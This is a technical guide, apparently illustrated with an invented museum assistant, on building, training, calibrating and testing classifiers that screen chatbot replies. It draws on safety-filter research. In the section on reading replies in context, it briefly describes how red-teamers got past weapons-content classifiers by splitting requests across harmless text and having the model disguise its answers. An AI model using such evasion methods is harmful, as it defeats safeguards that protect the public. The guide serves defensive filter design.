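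The easiest way to make an unfit example is to take a reply that fits one conversation and paste it into another. Most examples made this way are too easy. If a visitor asks about Roman coins and the reply describes the café, a filter can spot the mismatch by comparing words. A filter that learned only to compare words would pass "Up the main staircase, then left" when the wheelchair user asks the way to a gallery, because the reply is on topic. A few borrowed replies, such as "You're welcome!", will also fit by accident, so somebody has to check them.

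Borrowing replies works better between conversations that are nearly alike. The staircase directions suited another visitor who asked for the same gallery, but they become a hard negative in the wheelchair user's conversation, meaning an example that looks like one class and belongs to the other. The museum should also keep the original conversation, so that the same reply appears once as fitting and once as unfit. A filter that ignores the context can get only one of the two right.

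The generator's own failures best match what the filter will have to catch, but finding them takes a lot of reading. At a 2% failure rate, raters have to read 5,000 ordinary drafts to find 100 unfit ones. A general model can sort the drafts first so that people read only the suspicious ones, but the corpus will then lack any failures the model misses. A weaker generator fails more often, but not necessarily in the same way. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke several chatbots, and found that 29% of one model's replies were offensive, compared with 90% for a model set to be hostile. Such insults would be of little use in training the museum's filter, which has to catch a polite assistant's mistakes, such as forgetting about a wheelchair.

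### Provoking failures on purpose

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 turns. Crowdworkers chatted naturally with a bot in 14-turn conversations while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. After each reply, the worker estimated what share of people would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or half or more.

At least three other people who had passed a test on the categories then labelled each turn. A bot's reply counted as unsafe if the worker who prompted it had chosen "half or more", or if at least half of all the people who judged it called it unsafe. The worker's opinion got extra weight because someone taking part in a conversation usually pays closer attention than someone reading it later. Agreement on whether a turn was safe or offensive was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53.

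About 40% of the turns were offensive, but humans wrote two thirds of those. The number of examples useful for judging replies is therefore much smaller than the total.

Xu and colleagues told some workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing at the bot. This doubled the odds of an unsafe reply according to the workers' own labels, but raised them by about a fifth according to independent raters. The gap is a good reason not to rely on workers to label the replies they provoked. Workers also improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next, so a museum would do better to use a few people for several sessions than many people for one.

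The best classifier trained without the new data scored an F1 of 61.5 out of 100 on provoked conversations, and the one trained with it scored 80.8. On three older tests of single messages, the new classifier scored one and a half to two points lower than one of the same size trained without the new data, so provoked examples should supplement ordinary ones.

Removing the earlier turns from training lowered the score only from 80.8 to 78.3. A reply is often offensive on its own, so a classifier can do quite well without context. Museum staff have to try to provoke failures that do depend on context. They could mention a wheelchair early and ask for directions much later, pretend to be six years old, or try to make the Roman soldier sell them a ticket.

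Using rough labels for training, but not for testing, can save money. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier, longer version of the same research, describes a classifier for sensitive topics such as religion and medical advice. Its training labels came free from the names of the Reddit forums where people had posted. Many posts in a religious forum aren't about religion, so the researchers paid people to hold 131 conversations on the chosen topics and tested the classifier on the resulting 1,811 examples.

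### Writing examples from rules

A language model can also write the examples. Sharma and colleagues trained their filters against chemical-weapons content mostly this way, starting from written lists of what to block and what to allow. The process had four steps:

1. A language model wrote user requests covering every category on both lists. The researchers used a model without the usual training to refuse, since a refusal is useless as an example of a harmful reply.
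2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to those requests.
3. Another prompted model removed any refusals that had slipped through.
4. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the assistant's instructions and disguising the requests in known ways.

The researchers then added a pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues trained filters with and without the examples written from the list of harmless categories, and including them improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%. Both versions trained on the pool of ordinary text, so the gain came from the examples written for specific categories. Harmless examples help a filter catch harmful requests because the team set its thresholds by limiting how many harmless requests the filters could block. A filter that scores harmless requests more accurately can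 use a stricter threshold within that limit, so it catches more harmful ones.

Those categories included harmless chemistry, harmless talk about other things, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, which this filter was not meant to block. Dropping any of the three made the filters worse. In early experiments, the team also reduced false rejections by finding topics that a filter wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless list and retraining.

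Examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content help only if they are labeled correctly. The team left one batch of machine-written attacks out of the training data for later filters because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. The corpus was not small, and performance kept improving as it grew.

For the museum, one rule might be the basis for 20 invented conversations in which a visitor mentions limited mobility, each with one reply that gives a route using the lift and another that gives a route using the stairs. A person can check such a pair in seconds. The same model should write both replies. If people write the suitable replies and a model writes the unsuitable ones, the filter may learn to tell human writing from model writing, as Kannan and Vinyals's discriminator was trained to do.

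### Class balance and leaked conversations

A random sample of 500 museum drafts would contain about ten unfit ones, which is why training sets usually hold a much larger share. Mozes and colleagues used half and half. The cost is that the filter's scores no longer match the proportions in service. If only the proportions differ, a correction is simple:

odds of unfit in service = odds of unfit from the filter × (unfit ÷ fitting in service) ÷ (unfit ÷ fitting in training)

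Suppose a filter trained on equal numbers of fit and unfit drafts gives a draft a fit score of 0.10, so the odds that it is unfit are 9 to 1. If the ratio of unfit to fit drafts in actual use is 2 to 98, the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, and the draft has an 84% chance of being fit. The correction doesn't change the ranking of candidates, but anyone who read the raw score as a probability would reject far too many drafts. The correction also assumes that the unfit training examples resemble the unfit drafts in actual use, which may not be true of examples that were provoked or invented.

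Replies from one conversation share their context, so whole conversations should go into either the training set or the test set. If four replies from a conversation are used for training and a fifth for testing, the filter can score well by recognising the conversation. The released version of Bot-Adversarial Dialogue has 5,080 conversations for training, 513 for choosing between versions and 191 for testing. Paraphrases and translations of an example should go in the same set as the original, as should both halves of a matched pair.

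Public datasets can overlap by accident. One of the decision models that Iqbal and colleagues tested seemed to beat its underlying general model on a set of user requests. The advantage was no longer clear once they removed test requests that also appear in another public dataset.

### Finding out whether more labels would help

A learning curve shows whether more examples are likely to improve a particular filter. The museum sets its test conversations aside, trains the filter on 50 examples, then 100, 200 and 400, and plots its score on the same test each time. If the last doubling still brought a worthwhile gain, the next one probably will too.

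PaLM's results show how much the gain from adding examples can vary. Over the roughly 4.6 doublings from 80 examples to 2,000, F1 rose by about 3 points per doubling on sentences written to fool a classifier, and by about 1 point on four-turn bot conversations. At 1 point per doubling, a museum with 2,000 examples would have to label 2,000 more to gain one more point, and it would do better to look for a different kind of example.

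In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025), a fine-tuned language model got steadily better at summarizing customers' needs as its training set grew from 75 examples to 600, and then stopped improving. Drawing the 600 examples from four product categories worked as well as drawing them from ten. That model generated text, so 600 may not be the right number for a filter.

A learning curve that is flat at the start is weak evidence that more labels won't help. T5 XXL scored 0.18 with 80 sentences and 0.91 with 2,000, so stopping early would have missed the improvement. Single runs can also mislead. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* that four runs of one model failed to learn their task, while runs with other random seeds succeeded. With one run per corpus size, a failure like that could look as if extra labels had made the filter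 worse. Three runs per size, each on a different random sample, is a sensible minimum.

The test set also has to be large enough to show the gain. If it contains 100 unfit replies and the filter catches 80, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is too wide to detect an improvement of 1 or 3 points.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a filter wrongly rejects a share p of fitting replies. The chance that it rejects none of n independent fitting replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

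(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. With no errors among 300 fitting replies, the museum can say with 95% confidence that the false-rejection rate is below 1%. To get below 0.1% it needs 3,000. Each error pushes the requirement up:

| False rejections seen | Fitting replies needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
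| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 1,950 | 19,500 |

A test of 300 replies is harsh because a single error fails it. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. With 2,000 fitting replies, the museum could accept up to 12 errors, and the same filter would pass about 79% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested their later filters on 5,000 real conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Chance alone could have put that figure anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. If they had used 300 conversations, they would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no extra refusals.

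The arithmetic assumes that replies are independent, but replies from the same conversation are not. The usual adjustment divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number taken from each conversation and r is the correlation between their errors. With seven replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, 300 replies provide about as much information as 136 independent ones. Taking one reply from each of 300 conversations is better.

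The same rule applies to false acceptances, with unfit replies as the trials. Thirty unfit replies with no misses put the false-acceptance rate below 10%, and 300 put it below 1%. Finding 300 would require labelling 15,000 ordinary drafts. Provoked failures take far less work to collect, but they measure how the filter performs under provocation, so the museum should report the two results separately.

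A corpus big enough to train a filter can be much too small to test it. If the invented museum had 150 labelled replies and trained on 80, the filter could judge the other 70 perfectly and still have a true false-rejection rate of 4%, or higher if some of those 70 were unfitting. A more realistic plan would be 600 labelled replies for training and choosing between versions, 2,000 ordinary drafts for testing, and 260 deliberately provoked failures to add to the 40 or so expected among the ordinary drafts. With three raters per reply and 30 seconds per label, the labelling would take about 70 hours, nearly four fifths of it for the test.

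## Choosing and training the filter network

Suppose the hypothetical museum uses 500 of its 600 labelled replies to train the filter and the other 100 to choose between versions of it. The filter could be a small encoder, a language model with a classification head, a general model that follows written instructions, or a probe attached to the generator. These options differ in how many labels they need, how much computation they take to run, and how closely they depend on the generator.

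### Four ways to build a filter

An encoder is a network that reads a whole text at once and summarises it as a list of numbers, and one more layer computes the fit score from that list. BERT is the best-known example. Encoders are small and fast. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney sorted patents into five categories on a single modest GPU, an encoder with 149 million parameters processed 93 documents a second and scored an F1 of 0.852. A language model with three billion parameters processed fewer than two documents a second and scored 0.860, a difference of about three documents on their test of 400 patents. Encoders may work less well on conversations. *Opir* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, describes recent encoder-based filters as giving up some coverage and accuracy in an attempt to cut costs.

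A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every token in its vocabulary. Replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number turns the model into a classifier:

z = w · h

fit score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at its last token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's numbers can depend on the whole text, and the candidate should come after the context. In the smallest model that Sood and Savelka tested, w has just 1,024 weights, although training also adjusts some weights added inside the model.

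The alternative is to train the model to write its verdict as a word or letter. Sood and Savelka found the head 2 to 3 points more accurate than written verdicts at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, with no significant difference above 3 billion. Written verdicts are also sensitive to formatting. On one patent task, Yousefiramandi and Cooney got an F1 of 0.26 or 0.84 from the same model, depending on the format of its answers.

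A general model can judge replies without extra training if its prompt contains the museum's rules, the context and the candidate, so changing the rules only requires editing the prompt. But such judges can lean heavily toward flagging or toward not flagging. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave several models the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of the errors in four of 12 tests. Those are small, older models, but the newer GPT-5.4 mini still missed 19% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

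A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's activations, the numbers the generator computes internally while writing. Because these are already computed, a probe adds almost no computation. The museum could use one only if it ran the generator itself, because companies that sell access to a model rarely expose its activations.

| Option | Labels for training | Running cost | Dependence on the generator |
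|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder | Hundreds to thousands | Very low | None |
| Language model with a head | Often hundreds | Moderate | None |
| General model as judge | None | Highest | None, unless both are the same model |
| Probe | Hundreds to thousands | Almost nothing | Needs its activations, and retraining when it changes |

The museum can keep a separate filter when it changes its generator, although someone should check the filter on the new model's drafts. The filter also reads the conversation independently of the generator. If the generator was no longer accounting for the wheelchair when it wrote "staircase", its activations might contain little information about the wheelchair for a probe to detect. A judge built on the same model might make the same mistake.

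### Reading the reply in its context

Anthropic found that reading replies without their context was a weakness even in safety filters. The earlier work on weapons filters by Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the output. Attackers got past the first by scattering a request in pieces through harmless text, and past the second by having the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made sense only beside the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the group's January 2026 successor paper, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as first authors, instead used a single classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation.

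The researchers compared the designs by paying people to attack them using eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand, and the new one had two in 226,000, or 0.00885 per thousand. The new design took about 50% more compute to run because it used a larger model to read the output.

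These counts are small enough that, if the designs had been equally strong, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The designs also protected different generators, though the researchers think this made little difference. Attack times are some further evidence for the new design. Attackers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the new design, after 100 hours.

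In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) measured how much a filter improves when it examines the reply as well as the request. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply gradually instead of writing from left to right. Using 2,048 labelled requests, they trained one probe on the model's activations for the request and another on its activations for the still-blank reply. Attacks on their main model succeeded 63% of the time with no defence, 11% with the request probe alone and 3% with both probes.

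A network does not necessarily use all the context in its input. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained a safety filter on requests and replies together and tested it on 332 matched pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one was harmless and the other turned harmful partway through. The first version of the filter flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and never the harmless one alone. If it had been using the replies but misjudging them, it would have flagged only the harmless one in some pairs, so it was evidently judging the request. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

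The training data had encouraged the filter to judge replies by the request. Nearly 98% of the harmful replies in the data were harmful from the first token, so the request usually indicated whether the reply was harmful. Lenin and colleagues generated 106,043 more replies in matched pairs, trained a copy of the filter on them, and averaged the copy's weights with the original's. Average F1 on six safety tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, and false alarms fell by 38%.

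In an early attempt at this correction, different models wrote the harmless and harmful replies. The share of pairs that the filter got right jumped to 88%, but its F1 on the six tests rose by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the filter had partly learned to recognise which model had written each reply.

The museum's filter could develop the opposite fault and judge the reply without using the conversation. The museum can check for both faults by keeping some of its own matched pairs out of training and testing the filter on them.

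### The training loss

Training needs a number that says how wrong the filter is. For an example with label y (1 if the reply fits, 0 if it doesn't) and fit score p, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A fitting reply that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The software averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates how each weight affects the average, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The loss changes with z at a rate of p − y, so a fitting reply scored 0.1 has nine times as much influence on z as one scored 0.9.

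The loss is lowest when the score equals the true probability. If 70% of a group of similar drafts fit, the best score for the group is 0.7. The museum can therefore use the share of raters who approved a reply as its label, so a reply approved by four out of five raters gets 0.8 instead of 1. This may not help much, since Sharma and colleagues trained their probe on a larger classifier's graded scores and found that 0s and 1s worked about as well.

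Sood and Savelka used a different loss, which compares several candidates for the same question and raises the right one's score relative to the others. This suits reranking, but the loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every candidate's score would leave it unchanged. A threshold that works in one conversation may therefore fail in another.

### Making a score of 0.9 mean nine in ten

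A filter is calibrated if its scores match how often replies fit, so about nine in ten of the replies that score around 0.9 should fit. Cross-entropy encourages this on the training examples, but a large network can memorise 500 examples. Once it classifies them all correctly, it can still reduce the loss by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1, which makes it overconfident about new replies.

Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. After training, the museum divides z by a constant, T:

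fit score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. To choose T, the museum tries different values on labelled replies kept out of training and picks the one that gives the lowest cross-entropy. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident, with the best values of T between 2.7 and 9.0. A score of 0.99 would become 0.85 at a T of 2.7 and 0.62 at a T of 9.0.

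Hu measured the improvement by sorting decisions into ten groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. Temperature scaling reduced this average by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) also reports that temperature scaling works well for classifying replies, even when T comes from a single small dataset.

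Calibration doesn't make a filter better at telling fit replies from unfit ones. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. Temperature scaling never changes which of two replies scores higher, or which replies pass a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, however, a museum that scaled down overconfident scores would reject more replies unless it also lowered the threshold.

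If half of the museum's 100 held-out replies are unfit, the scaled scores still need correcting because unfit replies are rare in actual use. This correction raises a score of 0.85 to more than 0.99.

### Cascades and probes

Running a large classifier on every conversation is wasteful when nearly all of them are harmless. Sharma and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and sends suspicious conversations to a better one for a decision. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't refuse anyone, so the first stage can be strict. The average cost per conversation is

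cost = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic escalated. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second on everything.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. The updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three, and the cascade reduced it by a further factor of a little under two. The new system's rate of serious failures was almost the same as the single classifier's. However, experts outside the paid programme found attacks that worked on all the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

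The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the cost, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. At each token t, the probe takes the activations ψₜ from every layer of the generator, computes a score, and averages it over the last 16 tokens:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z̄ₜ))

A high score is bad here, unlike a high fit score. Averaging scores across tokens keeps one odd token from stopping a reply. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, the researchers use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number. For a generator with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

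Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe produces a score at every token. Take two invented museum replies that begin "To reach the Roman gallery, go up the". One continues with "ramp" and the other with "main staircase". Only the second is unfit for the wheelchair user, but ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for their shared opening towards 0.5. Sharma and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token by

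weightₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ),

where the sum covers every token position that gets a score. Tokens with low scores then count for little, so the probe can give the opening a low score even if the reply later goes wrong. In a harmless reply, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight. That is appropriate in a system where one alarm stops the reply.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, in which roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of their two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

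Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, which suggests that their errors were more independent. Two filters that each miss 10% of unfit replies will both miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors are identical.

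The final system runs the probe on all traffic, escalates about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per thousand queries | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 |
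| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 |

The 40-fold saving that the paper reports is the fall in cost from 150 to 3.5, and it includes the gains from newer models and better software. The failure rates are harder to compare because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade. A single failure is also weak evidence that the last system is the strongest.

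A cascade also misses every unfit reply that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the museum's first stage escalated 95% of unfit replies and its second stage caught 90% of those, the cascade would catch 85.5% overall.

### Scoring a reply as it streams

Many assistants display a reply while the generator is still writing it. A filter that needs the finished reply can't work with this kind of display unless the system retracts text the user has already read. A streaming filter scores the unfinished reply repeatedly and stops it if the score crosses a threshold. This adds two possible errors. The filter may stop a reply that would have turned out fine, or it may react after the user has seen the harmful part.

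Lenin and colleagues' filter stops a reply if one token's probability of harm reaches 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The first condition catches a harmful answer only one token long, and the second catches a gradual drift into harmful content. On one high-end GPU, the filter took about 24 milliseconds to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous replies. It delays the reply only if the generator takes less time than that to write each token. Other designs score less often. *PGuard* (2026), which reads the generator's activations, scored once every 10 tokens in its accuracy tests.

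The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of filter that Alibaba's Qwen team released, both built on the same models. One judges finished replies, and the other, the streaming version, judges every token. On the six English tests that Lenin and colleagues used, the streaming versions scored about 2.5 to 3 points lower in F1 than the others. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter trained to forecast where a reply is heading, using a linear head that gives a risk score at each token.

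For the museum, scoring finished replies makes more sense than scoring them as they stream. Streaming works best for faults that appear at a definite point, such as a dangerous instruction, but the filter can't detect that a reply never answers the question until the reply ends. The museum's replies are also short, and a system that compares several candidates has to wait for them to finish anyway.

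### Open filters that read both sides

Several recent safety filters with open weights read the request and the reply together. The table shows their average F1 scores, out of 100, on the same six English tests, as compiled by Lenin and colleagues.

| Filter | Year | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | 68.9 | No |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 | 80.9 | No |
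| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 81.3, 83.6 or 83.6 | No |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 78.8, 81.0 or 80.4 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 | 80.2 | No |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 | 82.5 | No |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | 0.8 | 83.6 | Yes |

HaloGuard's top ranking should be treated with some caution because its developers used the same six tests to choose its thresholds and to identify errors that their corrective training data should address, although they kept the test items out of training. Its performance also varied widely across tests, which the averages don't show. It missed 30% of the harmful replies in one test and wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones in another. Some of the measured errors were due to the tests rather than the filter. When the developers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they traced 19% to wrong labels and 18%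 to disagreements over policy.

These filters were trained on far more data than the museum could collect. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 14,000 examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 filter. But they learned to detect categories such as violence, self-harm and leaked personal data. None of those categories covers sending a wheelchair user up a staircase, and HaloGuard's policy counts a rude reply as safe unless it helps cause harm.

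The museum could use one of these filters for its safety question and build its own for the rest. Operators can also give gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 and Shieldstral their own written rules. *UniGuard* (2026) tests two other models, PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, which were trained to detect policy breaches. These are closer to what the museum needs, though it would have to test whether they can apply a rule about lifts and stairs. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reads a conversation and gives the assistant's message a numerical risk score, which would let the museum set its own threshold.

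Singapore's government uses a lightweight filter, described in *LionGuard 2* (2025), that catches unsafe content in local slang and acronyms. In the paper's example, such content gets past both the generator's own safety training and a commercial filter.

### What the museum could do with 500 labels

The museum would start with the general model and could use all 600 labels to find where its rules fail and to calibrate the scores. Running the model on every draft could be expensive. If the rules, context and draft come to 2,000 tokens, checking 100,000 drafts a day would take 200 million tokens.

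If the judge is too slow, too expensive or not accurate enough, I would use the 500 training labels to train a language model of one to four billion parameters with a classification head. With a few hundred to a few thousand labels, this type of filter outperformed an untrained model most often. The museum's 100,000 drafts average 3.5 a second over an eight-hour day. On Yousefiramandi and Cooney's GPU, a one-billion-parameter model handled 4.5 patents a second and a three-billion-parameter model 1.9, so the museum might need one or two such GPUs, and more at busy times.

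An encoder could do the same work in about 4% of one GPU's time, but 500 labels may be too few for it to learn to use the context. The museum could have its judge label several thousand more drafts and train the encoder on those. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, used a similar method for step-by-step reasoning, training a classifier with about 300,000 parameters on labels from three language-model judges. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 and took 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about a hundredth of the time a judge needed. That F1 measures agreement with the judges, so the museum would have to check its own encoder against human labels.

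The filter gains more from the extra drafts than from imitating a larger teacher model. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained an encoder to imitate a larger model on the patents they already had, and it scored 0.845 on the five-category task, slightly below the 0.852 it scored when they trained it directly on the labels.

A probe makes sense only if the museum runs an open-weight generator and expects to keep it. A probe that reads all 46 layers of the model in the earlier example would have about 188,000 weights to fit to 500 labels, which risks overfitting. Reading one layer reduces the number of weights to 4,096, although Sharma and colleagues got worse results with fewer layers.

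The museum could use whichever low-compute filter it trains as the first stage of a cascade and send only doubtful drafts to the general model. If 10% of drafts reached the general model, it would process 10,000 a day instead of 100,000.

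## Sampling, filtering and selecting replies

With a trained filter in hand, the museum has to decide how many drafts to request for each message and what to do with their scores. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n candidates from the generator.
2. Score each one together with its context.
3. Drop every candidate whose fit score is below the threshold.
4. Rank the rest and send the top one.
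5. If none remain, draw again or send the fallback.

The ranking in step 4 can use the fit score or something else, as in LaMDA's weighted sum of quality scores.

Extra candidates are useful only if they differ, and too much fine-tuning can make them too similar. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI generator on grade-school maths. With longer training, it solved more problems on a single attempt, but the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts soon fell, so they stopped after two passes through the data.

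### What filtering does to the generator's replies

Suppose the system uses a gate without ranking and redraws until a reply passes. Let a(reply) be the probability that the filter accepts a given reply, which is 0 or 1 if the threshold is fixed. The probability of drawing that reply and accepting it is P(reply | context) × a(reply). Summing this over all possible replies gives Z, the pass rate for that context.

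For the system to send the reply on draft k, the first k − 1 drafts must fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1). Since 1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + … = 1/Z, summing over every k gives

P(reply sent | context) = P(reply | context) × a(reply) / Z

The same sum gives the average number of drafts, 1/Z. The chance that n drafts all fail is (1 − Z)ⁿ.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Adding A Filter Based on The Discriminator to Improve Unconditional Text Generation*, tested a filter that checks machine-written image captions for signs of machine authorship and accepts doubtful ones only some of the time. They then trained a new classifier to tell the surviving captions from human ones. The classifier was wrong 32.5% of the time with no filter, 40.0% when the filter kept half the captions, and 40.8% when it kept a fifth. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Raising the average from two drafts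 per caption to five therefore increased the classifier's error rate by less than one percentage point.

Sampling n candidate replies at once and sending a random one that passes the filter gives the same distribution of replies as sampling one at a time and sending the first that passes. Ranking the passing replies and sending the best one changes that distribution.

### Why the average pass rate misleads

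The pass rate Z is specific to each context, so it can be low for some messages even if the average is high. At a pass rate of 0.2, four drafts all fail 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

In the invented museum, 2% of drafts are unfit. The filter catches 90% of those and rejects 1% of the fitting ones, so 97.2% of all drafts pass. If every message had that pass rate, four drafts would all fail less than once in a million messages. But unfit drafts probably cluster on certain messages. Suppose they all come from 2,222 of the day's 100,000 messages, such as questions from wheelchair users, and that 90% of the drafts for those messages are unfit. The overall figures stay the same, but only 18.9% of drafts for the hard messages pass. Four drafts would all fail for 43% of those messages, and about 960 visitors a day would get the fallback.

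*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how much repeated sampling can lose when some problems are much harder than others. A small Llama model solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

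Adding a second generator raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 points. The gain would have been about 5 points if the two models' failures had been independent, but the models tended to fail on the same problems. A museum that passes its failed messages to another language model should test that model on those messages, since its average performance is a poor guide to how well it will handle them.

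### Why a pass after several rejections deserves suspicion

For one of the museum's hard messages, 900 of every 1,000 drafts are unfit, and the filter accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 99 of the 100 fit drafts. So 90 of the 189 accepted drafts, or 48%, are unfit, even though the filter's error rates are the same as for any other message.

Redrawing makes this worse overall, because hard messages are more likely to need redraws. The table shows the number of replies in one day at the museum, rounded to the nearest ten, under different limits on the number of drafts.

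| Drafts allowed | Fitting replies sent | Unfit replies sent | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,020 | 200 | 2,780 |
| 2 | 98,170 | 360 | 1,470 |
| 4 | 98,440 | 600 | 960 |
| No limit | 98,940 | 1,060 | 0 |

A reply that passes on the first draft has a 0.2% chance of being unfit, compared with 12% on the second draft and 46% on the third. The chance rises because each rejection is evidence that the message is hard, not because it makes the next draft worse. After two rejections, the message is almost certainly hard.

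Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this possibility while building a filter to keep injuries out of machine-written fiction. It suggested making the filter stricter as it rejects more replies.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect on maths problems. They drew up to eight answers per problem from an open model, Qwen3-8B, and ran a program that checks only whether the final answer matches, so answers with faulty reasoning can pass. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a passing answer. Mathematicians with doctorates then read 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group they came from. The mathematicians rejected 28% of the answers when the first pass came within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With 100 answers per group, the first increase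 could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be.

Two language models that judged larger samples also detected a rise, but one detected about half as many faulty answers as the mathematicians did, and the other about a quarter as many. The museum should therefore have people read the replies that pass late.

The simplest remedy is to cap redraws. In the museum's table, the first redraw adds 1,150 fitting replies and 160 unfit ones. Most of this gain comes from easy messages whose good first drafts the filter had wrongly rejected. Allowing two more drafts adds only 270 fitting replies and 240 unfit ones. With these numbers, the museum should redraw once and then use the fallback.

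The other remedy is a stricter threshold after each rejection, but it may have to be very strict. Suppose the filter's scores are calibrated for ordinary traffic, where 2% of drafts are unfit, and a candidate scores 0.99. If 90% of the drafts for that message are unfit, the odds that the candidate is unfit are 441 times what its score implies:

(90 ÷ 10) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) = 441

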